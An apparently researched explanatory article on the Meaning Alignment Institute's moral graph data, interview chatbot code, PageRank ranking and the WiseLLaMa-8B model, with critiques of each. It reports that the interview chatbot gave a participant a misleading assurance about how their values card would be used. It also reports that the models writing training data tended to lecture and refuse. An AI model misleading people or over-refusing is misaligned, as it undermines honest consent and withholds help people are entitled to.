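# The Meaning Alignment Institute's open moral graph data, code, model and explorer

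## What the institute has released and the ideas needed to use it

The Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) is a nonprofit that asks people what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should pay attention to when it answers a question, and tries to build models that act on the replies. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, MAI says it aims to align AI "with human values and meaning". Since October 2023 it has released a dataset of values from 500 Americans, a website for browsing it, the code of the chatbot that interviewed them, and a small language model with its data and code.

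MAI trained its language model, WiseLLaMa-8B, on synthetic conversations, meaning ones that a language model wrote, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* model card. It did not train the model on the American data, which comes from 500 participants who contributed to a "moral graph", a set of values joined by arrows that run from a less wise value to a wiser one. The data and the model are easy to confuse, partly because MAI called the whole effort Democratic Fine-Tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). In 2023 it planned to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the graph. Oliver Klingefjord later proposed in *Wise AI*, a request for funding, to generate synthetic data according to the same theory of values and fine-tune an open model on that instead.

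### The grant and the first trial

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The terms explain much of what MAI later published. OpenAI's call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), required each team to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023, and release its code under an open-source licence. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). In its list of winning projects, OpenAI (2023) names Joe Edelman, Oliver Klingefjord and Ivan Vendrov as the Democratic Fine-Tuning team.

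Edelman and Klingefjord gave MAI's own reasons for wanting the data in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published in August 2023. They worried about models built to follow "operator intent", meaning whatever the person or company running the model wants. They expected political parties and marketers to tune models against one another, and feared that obedient systems would later replace the soldiers, officials and fund managers who now sometimes refuse a bad order. They wanted a model that acts on human values, and thought people would accept one only if they had a visible part in choosing those values.

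Edelman and Klingefjord also thought existing ways of writing values down were too coarse. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a model against a short written list of principles. They objected that no such list could cover the medical, family and workplace situations in which people consult a chatbot, and that a model can interpret a word like "helpful" in ways nobody can check. They wanted something closer to case law, with many specific judgements that outsiders can inspect.

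The Meaning Alignment Institute published its first results on 24 October 2023 in *OpenAI x DFT*. The dates of the two main publications after that come from the institute's newsletter archive. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), an academic paper, came out on 29 March 2024. It contains the formal definitions and calls the method of collecting values and building the graph Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). Ryan Lowe worked on it mostly while he was a researcher at OpenAI, which had also paid for the trial. The paper leaves the training of a model for later. On 5 December 2024, the institute presented WiseLLaMa-8B as a prototype in an essay called *Model Integrity*.

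### What counts as a value

MAI builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a dear friend. The person wants a place that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in the friendship. Both criteria shape the choice, but only the wish for intimacy belongs to a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

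MAI calls anything a person attends to when making a choice an attentional policy. Checking the opening hours and looking for a quiet corner to talk in are both examples. The paper calls a policy *constitutive* if the person regards attending to that thing as part of living well, and not just as a means. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card is the written record of one value, with a title, a short summary and a list of the policies.

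The scheme depends heavily on the distinction between constitutive and instrumental, which is not sharp. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues call their distinctions "a bit vague" and put a proper defence outside the scope of the paper. In the trial, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 had to draw the distinction in the middle of a conversation. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot double-checks that it has not planted a value in someone's mind or settled for one that merely sounds good. But a parent who mentions checking that the homework is done could mean it as a way to get better grades or as part of being an attentive parent, and the card may well depend on which follow-up question the chatbot asks.

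### Why the cards record attention

The paper's best example is the word "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that people might all sum up with that word:

- *Epistemic Humility* is about matching what one claims to the evidence. A person with this value attends to doubts that arise from the limits of their methods, and to the difference between facts and speculation.
- *Honest Exchange* is about being understood. The person attends to how a listener could misread their words, to details that give a full picture, and to openings for the other person to share what they know.
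- *Embodied Authenticity* is about speaking in line with oneself. The person attends to bodily sensations of openness or constriction, and to moments when their words clash with an inner sense of truth.

Three people could tick "honesty" on a questionnaire and each mean a different one of these three things. The difference matters even more when steering a chatbot. If a user asks whether a new drug works, a model that follows *Epistemic Humility* would point out that the only trial was small. A model that follows *Honest Exchange* would phrase its answer more carefully and invite the user to add what they know. It is harder to see how a chatbot could use the bodily sensations in *Embodied Authenticity*, except perhaps to help a user who is trying to speak up about something difficult. A card can therefore describe a human value precisely and still need adapting before a machine can use it.

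Opinion-gathering tools have the same problem with ambiguity. Anthropic tried a version of Constitutional AI in which members of the public voted on one another's statements through the online platform Pol.is. Statements that gained support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that voting for the same statement shows that two people share a value, or that anyone could say which value it was. MAI can instead compare the attentional policies listed on people's cards. If two cards would lead to the same choices in the same situation, MAI treats them as one value and merges them, which it calls deduplication.

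MAI also avoided slogans and preferences because it expected people to disagree less about the values underneath them. One question in the trial came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted advice. A participant on the left might begin with "pro-choice", and one on the right with the view that she should follow her religious leader. In the interviews, people with broadly these outlooks arrived at criteria such as encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and helping her find people with more life experience, which a single reply could satisfy. MAI makes the same complaint about the World Values Survey, a large international poll in which people are asked whether we rely too much on science and too little on faith, but never what they think either one protects.

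This argument is reasonable, but some of the agreement comes from the format itself. Under the Meaning Alignment Institute's (MAI's) definition, a commitment such as white supremacy is not a value. MAI explains that the chatbot looks for a motive behind it that others can relate to, such as protecting one's community, and a language model then words the card so that people of different ideologies can embrace it. Someone whose real concern is that their own side should win cannot record that on a card. MAI is open about this restriction and advises against using the process for questions where one group must lose. In a survey after the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, so most people did not feel that the interview had distorted their views. Still, the cards are best read as what people endorsed after a conversation meant to find common ground, and they would be a poor substitute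 for a poll.

### Scenarios, contexts and edges

The moral graph adds guidance that the cards alone don't give on which value to follow when several apply. One pair of cards from the trial shows how.

A scenario is a question that a user might put to a chatbot. The trial used three. One was the abortion question, another was about the weapons that rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the third came from a parent who wanted to know how to make a ten-year-old son behave when he sat at his computer and refused to do his homework. Some participants thought the chatbot should help the parent instil discipline, and their value appears on a card titled *Inspiring Discipline*. Others wanted it to help the parent find out what the boy cares about and build on that, and their value appears on a card titled *Igniting Curiosity*.

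MAI showed participants a short story, written by a language model, about a parent who used to focus on *Inspiring Discipline* and now finds that *Igniting Curiosity* covers everything they need. It then asked whether the parent had become wiser, not which value participants preferred. Broad agreement that the parent had become wiser produced an edge, which is an arrow from *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity*.

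Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" in a narrow sense. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This could be because A makes clear what was really important about B, or because A balances B with some other concern. The arrow in the parenting example therefore records a judgement that a parent who attends to the boy's curiosity has already taken care of whatever made discipline worth caring about. This is a stronger claim than that curiosity outranks discipline. A reader who disagrees with an edge needs to dispute this stronger kind of claim, as plenty of parents would here.

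Each edge applies only within a context, a short phrase describing the morally relevant aspect of a scenario. One of the paper's examples is "When advising someone in distress." A language model writes these phrases from the scenarios. A context is more general than the question it came from, so the same one can apply to a frightened teenager and an exhausted parent. MAI hopes this will let judgements from three scenarios apply to situations that no participant considered.

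In the paper's notation, a moral graph is a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E), where S stands for the scenarios, C for the contexts, U for the users, V for the values and E for the edges. MAI chooses the scenarios and recruits the users, and the elicitation process, a function from (S, U) to (C, V, E), returns the contexts, values and edges. In the formal definition, an edge is one user's judgement that one value is wiser than another, but in the finished graph, which has 85 values and 100 edges, it is an arrow on which participants broadly agreed.

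Klingefjord and colleagues chose this structure over a simple vote for two reasons. First, what matters to people depends on their circumstances, and people learn, so averaging everyone's values would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Second, arrows combine separate judgements. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the graph preserves a path from B through A to D, which a count of votes for single values would lose. This only works if moral judgements can be chained together, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that assumption needs more research.

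### The releases

The October 2023 report came with the explorer and with open data about the participants, their experience of the process and their contributions. It also pointed readers to a repository with an export of the graph and a schema, which describes the export's fields. In January 2024, OpenAI published the grant teams' code together on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The releases related to the model followed later that year.

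| Release | Date | Host | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph data export | October 2023 | MAI's project repository | The graph from the 500-person trial, with its schema | Inspect |
| Moral graph explorer | October 2023 | MAI's website | A visual browser for the same graph | Inspect |
| Interview chatbot code | January 2024 | GitHub, through OpenAI's collection of grantees' code | Software for interviewing people and building a graph from their answers | Collect |
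| Dataset-generation code | 2024 | GitHub | Code that produced the synthetic training conversations | Train |
| Training datasets | 2024 | Hugging Face | The synthetic conversations themselves | Train |
| WiseLLaMa-8B | December 2024 | Hugging Face | A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that marks the values behind parts of its answers | Evaluate |

MAI's terms change from one release to the next, which can confuse anyone who tries to combine the releases. In August 2023 MAI called the things people value "considerations", and in the October report it called the lines on a card "evaluation criteria". They are "attentional policies" in the paper and "attention policies" on the model card. In the model's output, each one appears in a field named "consideration", beside a "choice type" that describes the user's situation and serves roughly the same purpose as a context.

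The comparisons between values, which form the arrows of a moral graph, seem to have dropped out between the trial and the model. In a list of projects under way, the Meaning Alignment Institute described the basis for its open-source model as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". *Model Integrity*, the institute's later account of the training, describes a strong language model reasoning about what kind of situation a user is in and what it would be wise to attend to there. The institute mentions no step in which a person or a model compares one value with another. WiseLLaMa-8B therefore tests values cards as a way to guide a model's answers, but it offers little evidence about whether the arrows would improve those answers.

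## Reading the moral graph data and the explorer

The moral graph from the 2023 trial is small. A patient reader could get through all its values cards in an afternoon. It takes more work to find out what each arrow stands for and how many people agreed with it. These are the five parts of G = (S, C, U, V, E), as Klingefjord and colleagues describe them for the trial:

| Part | What it holds | Number | Example |
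|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (S) | Questions a user might ask a chatbot | 3 | The parent whose son refuses to do his homework |
| Contexts (C) | Short phrases for the morally relevant aspect of a scenario | Not stated | "When motivation is an issue" |
| Users (U) | Participants | 500 | One American adult |
| Values (V) | Values cards after deduplication | 85 | *Igniting Curiosity* |
| Edges (E) | Arrows to a wiser value, each tied to a context | 100 | From *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity* |

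MAI recruited 500 participants, the minimum that OpenAI required, through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. It matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. But each participant then chose one of the three scenarios to discuss, so the people who discussed abortion, for example, may be less representative of the country than the full sample. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say how many people chose each scenario.

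### The export and the participant data

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report does not list the fields in the graph export or the open participant data, so the schema is the first thing to read. The participant data presumably includes the survey answers. According to the report, the repository has further notes on how MAI built the graph.

Someone who only wants to look up guidance needs the cards, the contexts and the finished edges. To check the edges, a reader also needs a count of each kind of response for every pair of values that participants judged, including the pairs that MAI rejected.

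OpenAI has a second copy of the project's code in the "democratic_fine_tuning" folder of its collection of the grantees' work. As of January 2025, that collection was last changed in March 2024. OpenAI describes the contents as code, so the data is more likely to be in MAI's own repository.

Some of the material is sensitive. To find participants with first-hand experience of abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model check whether each person had "explicitly mentioned that they have had or considered having an abortion", and it flagged 60 conversations. The paper describes these only as a group, but its appendix prints one participant's whole conversation. The transcript is anonymized, but a friend might recognise the account because the participant talks about a past pregnancy scare, their thoughts about abortion at the time and how their religious views have changed since.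 Before reusing or republishing the participant data, it is worth checking whether the files contain chat text and whether an identifier links that text to a person's age, sex and politics.

### Finding and tracing a value in the explorer

The explorer shows each values card as a node and each edge as an arrow pointing to the value that participants thought wiser. The values they thought wisest have arrows coming in and none going out. One path starts from presenting diverse viewpoints as a bulleted list, which the Meaning Alignment Institute said ChatGPT tended to do at the time. Participants thought it wiser to help the user find a human mentor or explore different options, and wiser still to help them think critically about the viewpoints.

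Blue nodes mark values that two sides both consider wiser than their own. MAI says it confirmed this pattern by searching its data for cases where a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged a third value wiser. As described, one Republican and one Democrat could satisfy that search. Blue nodes are a good place to look for agreement across parties, but measuring the extent of that agreement requires vote counts by party.

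A missing arrow between two values doesn't always mean that participants found them equally wise. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, arrows join fewer than 3% of them, and nobody compared most pairs. In other cases participants compared two values and found neither wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues mention *Igniting Curiosity* and a value about fostering a healthy family environment, which participants treated as important in separate ways.

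Klingefjord and colleagues say that anyone can trace each winning value back to individual users' input. To do this, a reader starts from a context, finds its top-ranked card, follows the arrows that lead into that card, and looks up the conversations that produced the cards along the way. The conversation in the paper's appendix lets readers follow one case.

The participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. The interview led to a card titled *Religious Adherence*, which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. This card belongs to the graph's branch about religion, where the winning value is *Faith-anchored personal growth*. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

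The conversation also contains an objection that the card omits. The participant accepted *Religious Adherence* "only with fellow Christians", because helping people follow other religions would violate their own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. This was misleading, since MAI wanted to train one model for everybody. The card kept its general wording. Tracing a value to its conversation can therefore reveal a condition missing from the graph, as well as confirm where the value came from.

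### How votes become edges

Each participant judged three of the short stories about someone moving from one value to another, so 500 participants made at most 1,500 judgements. That would be an average of 15 for each of 100 edges, but the real average is probably lower because some judgements went to pairs that never became edges.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report describes two tests for an edge. Participants could judge the change to be an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or they could say they were unsure. MAI first threw out an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. It then threw out edges with high entropy, a measure of how widely the responses were scattered.

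Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the four responses, where p is the share of votes that each one received. It is 0 bits if everyone gives the same response and 2 bits if the votes split equally four ways. Here are two invented pairs of values with 20 votes each:

| Pair | Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated or parallel | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.19 bits |
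| Second | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.86 bits |

For the first pair, the shares are 0.75, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, and their contributions to the entropy are about 0.31, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.33. This pair would probably become an edge. In the second pair, only two people think the arrow should point the other way, so it might well pass the direction test. But half the voters saw no gain or loss in wisdom or could not decide, and the entropy is close to its maximum, so MAI would probably drop the pair. The report gives no cut-off for either test and refers readers to the code.

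Low entropy alone doesn't justify drawing an arrow between two values, because the entropy would also be zero if all 20 people called the values unrelated.

Klingefjord and colleagues describe a simpler procedure in the 2024 paper. Participants answer yes, no or not sure, and a majority in favour creates an edge. This can give a different result from the 2023 rule. Suppose 11 people say that a change made someone wiser, six say it made them less wise and three are unsure. The rule in the paper would create an edge, because 11 is a majority of the 20. Under the 2023 rule, MAI would probably reject the edge, because six of the 17 people who took a side opposed it, which looks like a substantial minority.

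The totals differ too. In 2023 MAI had 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider and dropped two because people disagreed about their direction, leaving at most 69. The paper reports 100 edges, with unresolved conflicts left out about 4% of the time. Neither publication explains the change. More votes may have come in, or the looser rule may have let more edges through. MAI may also have counted differently, because the 2023 report ties an edge to a set of contexts and the paper ties it to one, so one edge could have become several. Anyone quoting figures from an export should first count its edges and check whether it records three kinds of response or four.

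MAI also removed cycles, in which A is wiser than B, B is wiser than C, and C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle and ignored its edges when they built the graph. They take the near absence of cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent. It is some evidence, but a graph with barely more edges than values has few places where a cycle could form.

The stories are a bigger worry. The paper prints the story GPT-4 wrote for the move from *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity*. The narrator relied on routines, felt exhausted, and then discovered through a conversation about astronomy that curiosity made discipline unnecessary. A participant could easily agree that this person had grown wiser and still doubt that the lesson applies to a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The story also presents only one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge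 that GPT-4's biases could affect the edges and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. MAI could test this by giving half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction.

### How PageRank picks a winner

MAI ranks the values in each context with PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A value gains more from an arrow if the value at the other end has a high score.

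Klingefjord and colleagues use the path B→A→D to show how separate judgements combine. A and D each have one direct vote, so a simple count would leave them tied.

PageRank can break the tie. Imagine a reader who follows an arrow 85% of the time and jumps to a random card otherwise. The 85% is the damping factor, and 0.85 is the conventional choice. No arrow leaves D, so a reader who reaches it moves to one of the three cards at random, which spreads D's score evenly. If each letter stands for that value's score, then:

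- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3
- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)
- D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

The 0.05 is each card's share of the random jumps, or 0.15 divided by three. The scores must add up to 1, so they are about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores highest because its vote comes from A, which has support from B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know and then following the referrals.

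The paper does not give PageRank's damping factor or explain how MAI treats cards with no outgoing arrows, so anyone trying to reproduce the published ranking needs the code. Basic PageRank also gives the same weight to an arrow with 15 supporters out of 20 as to one with 11 out of 20. Since MAI picks winners separately for each context, a winner may depend on very few arrows. It would be sensible to check the arrows behind a "winning value" before citing it as the view of 500 Americans.

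Klingefjord and colleagues hope this method will bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. They tested the idea on the abortion question, treating women who had considered an abortion as the experts. The 60 flagged conversations contained 20 values. The most common, *Informed Autonomy*, came up in 22% of the conversations. As they added votes from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

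That is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often people without this experience articulated *Informed Autonomy*, or what happened to the other 19 values. It may have risen because it appealed to most people, regardless of who proposed it. A stronger test would follow all 20 values and compare them with values that were equally common among everyone else.

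### What participants thought of the process

After the trial, MAI showed participants their own value in the graph beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, they give the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one over their own. These are different findings, because a participant could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value. The main text's description is more detailed and probably the one to rely on, but it is weaker evidence that participants accepted the ranking itself.

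The Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) also reports that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and that about 75% gained respect for other participants after seeing their values. In its summary, MAI describes this as respect for people "across the political divide", which goes further than MAI's own description of the survey question.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two exercises on Pol.is, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's public exercise on rules for a chatbot and started from 25 of the same statements. The other asked about the abortion scenario and started from 25 opening messages that participants had sent to MAI's chatbot. Participants answered on a five-point scale, with a 4 or 5 counting as agreement. MAI's process scored higher on every question that Klingefjord and colleagues considered relevant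 to legitimacy.

The abortion exercise is the closer comparison because it used one of MAI's own scenarios. But MAI surveyed all its participants, including those who had discussed parenting or the rioters' weapons. The formats also differed. MAI's participants talked with an attentive chatbot as part of a process that took a median of 15 minutes, while those on Pol.is voted on short statements. MAI's participants may simply have liked being listened to. To find out whether the graph added anything, MAI would need a group that had the interview and then voted on the cards in the ordinary way.

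Klingefjord and colleagues also asked whether people with strong ideological views felt the process had pushed them towards someone else's position. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no correlation between that rating and how well participants thought their values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that ideological participants didn't feel cheated. The result is only weak evidence about whether an organised campaign could influence the graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues leave malicious participants for later work.

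All these people were judging the process, and the Meaning Alignment Institute points out that none of them had used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Whether the values carry over to other questions

A graph built from three scenarios is useful to a chatbot only if its values apply to many others. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants a mix of values from their own scenario and the other two, and asking which would be wise to apply in their own. Participants chose values from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw them, and values from another scenario 38.3% of the time.

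Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that the values generalize, but the cards may instead be so broad that they fit almost any request for advice. A card about helping someone think through a choice would suit a pregnant teenager or an exhausted parent, but it might give a model little guidance on how to treat them differently. Participants rejected more than 60% of what they saw, so they were not approving everything. Still, one would expect cards written for the same question to have at least some advantage.

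The way MAI selected the cards makes the result harder to interpret. MAI took 12 popular values and 12 recent ones, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it resembled what the participant already cared about, which would narrow any gap between the two groups of cards. The result fits both readings, and a random selection of cards would have been a better test. It would help even more to check whether a model gives noticeably different answers when it follows different cards.

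The paper's other evidence is a single conversation between one of its authors and GPT-4 about a child who does not want to take his Ritalin. It is also the clearest example of how to use the data. At each turn, GPT-4 describes the current context in a short phrase, matches the phrase to contexts in the graph, retrieves a winning card and works out which of the card's attentional policies apply. The cards seem to give GPT-4 specific guidance, but an author's own demonstration cannot show how often the matching would go wrong.

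Klingefjord and colleagues do not know whether people in countries such as Nigeria or China would converge as the Americans did. They also note that participants described the values they would use themselves, and that a good value for a human therapist may be a poor one for a chatbot in the same role. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to repeat the process with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the language model would cost $50,000.

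## Running the interview chatbot and the WiseLLaMa model

Anyone who wants a moral graph on other questions, or from another country, has to run new interviews. MAI's code for this is a web application that takes each participant from a scenario to a finished values card. Participants then vote on stories about other people's cards. Klingefjord and colleagues report that in the trial this took a median of 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words that a language model reads or writes) per person. At that rate, 500 participants would have used about 17.5 million tokens.

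### From a scenario to a values card

After choosing a scenario, the participant reads the user's question and writes what they think ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People usually start with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The prompts give the chatbot four ways to get from there to what the person pays attention to:

- *Similar choices:* The chatbot usually begins by asking what the person attends to when they choose by the value they are describing.
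- *Underlying good:* If the person gives a rule or slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- *The user's history:* If the person has no answer, the chatbot can ask about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one.
- *Role models:* If no story comes to mind, the chatbot can ask about someone the person admires, and what that someone would attend to.

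Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, it checks that they matter to the person in themselves, not just as a means to something else. The card is then written with a separate prompt, and the participant can edit it until they are satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, so about 15 did not. The interview and card-writing prompts are in the repository but not in the paper.

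Before the participant sees the new card, the code checks whether someone else has already expressed the same value. It turns the card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for nearby cards in a shared pool. The embedding leaves out the title, so two different values called "Honesty" would not match because of their name. GPT-4 then judges whether any nearby card is really the same, using these criteria:

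- A person following one list of policies would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other.
- Someone who wrote one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would put any remaining difference down to an oversight and agree to correct both.

If GPT-4 finds a match, the participant sees the existing card in place of their own and says how well it represents them. Otherwise the new card goes into the pool. After the process, MAI asked participants about their merged cards, and 95% felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues believe further tweaks could raise this to 99%.

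Most values were merged with others. If each of the roughly 485 people who finished an interview contributed one value, the graph's 85 cards represent five or six people each on average, and most participants ended up with a card that GPT-4 had written from someone else's conversation. The pool of cards starts empty, so earlier participants set the wording for later ones. An adopter could run the same saved interviews through the code in a different order and check whether it produces similar cards.

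### Writing the stories and collecting votes

During interviews, the code prepares stories in the background. It first uses a prompt to group cards that could be more and less wise versions of one another. For each pair, GPT-4 then identifies what both values were really about, what moving to the second value clarified, and what happens to each policy on the first card.

For the move from *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity*, GPT-4 first described both values as being about achievement and personal growth. It then replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guiding people towards their passions, and wrote that achievement can be more fulfilling when it comes from curiosity. After these steps, it wrote the short first-person story that participants saw. The prompts are in linking.ts.

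This is a good way to get a coherent story, but it requires GPT-4 to find a shared purpose. A parent might value discipline because a child has to learn to do dull things too, and that reason is lost if GPT-4 treats discipline as having always been about personal growth. Participants see the two cards and the finished story, but not the intermediate reasoning. An adopter should save that reasoning and have someone read it before participants see the story.

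Each participant votes on the three stories closest to their own value. The first few participants will have few cards or stories to respond to, so a small trial would benefit from starting with some interviews just to build up the pool.

### An interview that went wrong

The conversation behind the *Religious Adherence* card reads more like a failure than a success. Klingefjord and colleagues present it as a success because it drew a personal value out of the most ideological opening message on the abortion question.

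The participant's first message called abortion murder and said that life is sacred to God. The chatbot asked for a personal story, and then for another, instead of taking the obvious next step of asking what good the rule against abortion protects. The participant described having been scared and worried in the past, and said they now look to the Bible for guidance and think about how others would feel.

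The card leaves out the unborn child and other people's feelings. It includes "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing", although the participant had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing. GPT-4 may have made this up, or the code may have found a match and shown a card from an earlier interview. Adopters should save both the original draft and the card the participant saw, so they can tell which happened.

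The check for merely instrumental policies is hard to find in this conversation. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values, and they said yes to both. But confidence is a benefit of consulting the Bible, which makes the policy sound like a means. It would have been better to ask whether they would still want to consult the Bible if it didn't make them feel more confident.

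The participant accepted the card when they first saw it, but only for Christians. The chatbot gave its misleading assurance that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, and asked whether they were now satisfied. They said no. It then asked them to think only of their own conversations with ChatGPT. They said yes, but again only for Christians, and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

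The participant held to their condition throughout, and was right to worry about other users because MAI was pooling the cards for one shared model. At a minimum, the prompt should explain how the cards will be used and let people decline.

Better wording would not solve the whole problem. A card that told ChatGPT to support only Christians in their faith would have accurately reflected the interview, but MAI wants cards that people of different outlooks can embrace. The process has no good way to handle a value whose holder objects to extending it to others.

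### What to replace and what to test

Anyone running the code today has to replace GPT-4. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI says that a model it has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so unmodified code will probably fail at the start of the interview.

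The embedding model also needs checking. According to a correction in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, the embedding model text-embedding-3-small is not being deprecated. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so anyone who switches models has to recompute the embedding of every card already in the pool.

A newer model may well interview better than GPT-4 did, but MAI's success rates don't apply to it. For instance, it could merge cards more readily or write more persuasive stories. Running the published transcript through the new setup would be an easy first check.

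Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute warned that its chatbot could "lead the witness" and produce cards that don't represent a person's position, or plant values that serve whoever runs the system. The 95% acceptance rate can't rule this out, because people may agree to almost any warm, well-written card. An adopter could test this by showing some participants a card that the matching step had judged different from theirs and asking how well it represents them. If most people accepted that card too, the 95% rate would be very weak evidence that the chatbot's cards represent people's values.

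MAI also worried that the interview would work less well for people with weaker English, less education or little practice in examining their own motives. A new trial should record who gives up and at what point. It would take little effort to start with invented participants, played by a person or another model, whose views the tester already knows. One might attach a condition to their value, as the *Religious Adherence* participant did, and another might have only a practical concern. The tester can then check whether the chatbot keeps the condition and whether it presents the practical concern as a value.

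### How MAI trained WiseLLaMa-8B

WiseLLaMa-8B runs without any of the interview software. MAI started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, and trained it further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions and answers to make those answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference to keep the new version from changing too much.

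The Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) describes on the model card how it made the synthetic training data. It sourced and generated three types of user question, which it calls harmful, heavy and exploratory. For each question, a strong language model reasoned about the user's situation and what it would be wise to attend to. MAI then checked that these considerations were constitutive, a condition the interview chatbot also applies to people's answers. Finally, MAI generated a reply that took the reasoning into account and marked which parts drew on which value.

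In its December 2024 essay, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes how it wanted the model to respond to a user who wants revenge on a former partner. The model should try to understand the user's perspective, without refusing or going along with the plan, and might lead them towards a journaling exercise or some restorative gesture.

The essay describes several faults in the data. Every conversation has only one or two turns, so the model sometimes infers too much from a first message when it should ask a question. The values lean towards introspection and "coaching", and phrases such as "I hear you" appear too often. The suggestions are also rigid, with rock climbing and skydiving recommended to people who want intensity, whatever their circumstances. The models that wrote the data tended to lecture and refuse, which MAI had to counteract. For next time, MAI suggests using a model without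 harmlessness training and generating a larger dataset that it can filter.

These faults probably matter most in the SFT stage. In experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT generally establishes a model's values. If that holds here, anyone retraining WiseLLaMa should clean up the example answers before working on the preference pairs. But Meta had already post-trained the Instruct model, so MAI was changing existing values.

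The model card doesn't explain how MAI chose the better and worse answers for DPO. A funding request on Manifund, a charitable fundraising website, had promised an academic paper along with the dataset and model, but according to the model card, no paper accompanies the model. Readers can look for these details in the dataset-generation code instead.

Someone with their own moral graph could make the pairs from its arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest writing a reply for each value that applies in a context and ranking the replies by the values' positions in the graph. In the homework scenario, a reply based on *Igniting Curiosity* would rank above one based on *Inspiring Discipline*. They proposed this for training a reward model, which scores replies, and say the idea needs more work. DPO could use the same pairs directly.

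### Reading the value tags

WiseLLaMa-8B puts tags around parts of its answers. Each opening "value" tag has two fields, a "choice-type" for the user's situation and a "consideration" for the attentional policy. In the model card's example, the choice type is "forbidden thrills" and the consideration is "FEELINGS of being fully alive and present in the moment". The tags enclose a statement that extreme sports can provide an intense rush of adrenaline. MAI's demo displayed the considerations to users as a values card.

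Each tag in WiseLLaMa's output names a value, but it doesn't prove that the value caused the text. The model learned to produce tags and advice together, so it could attach a plausible consideration to advice it would have given anyway. The model card's claim that the tags "provide transparency into the model's decision-making process" is therefore too strong.

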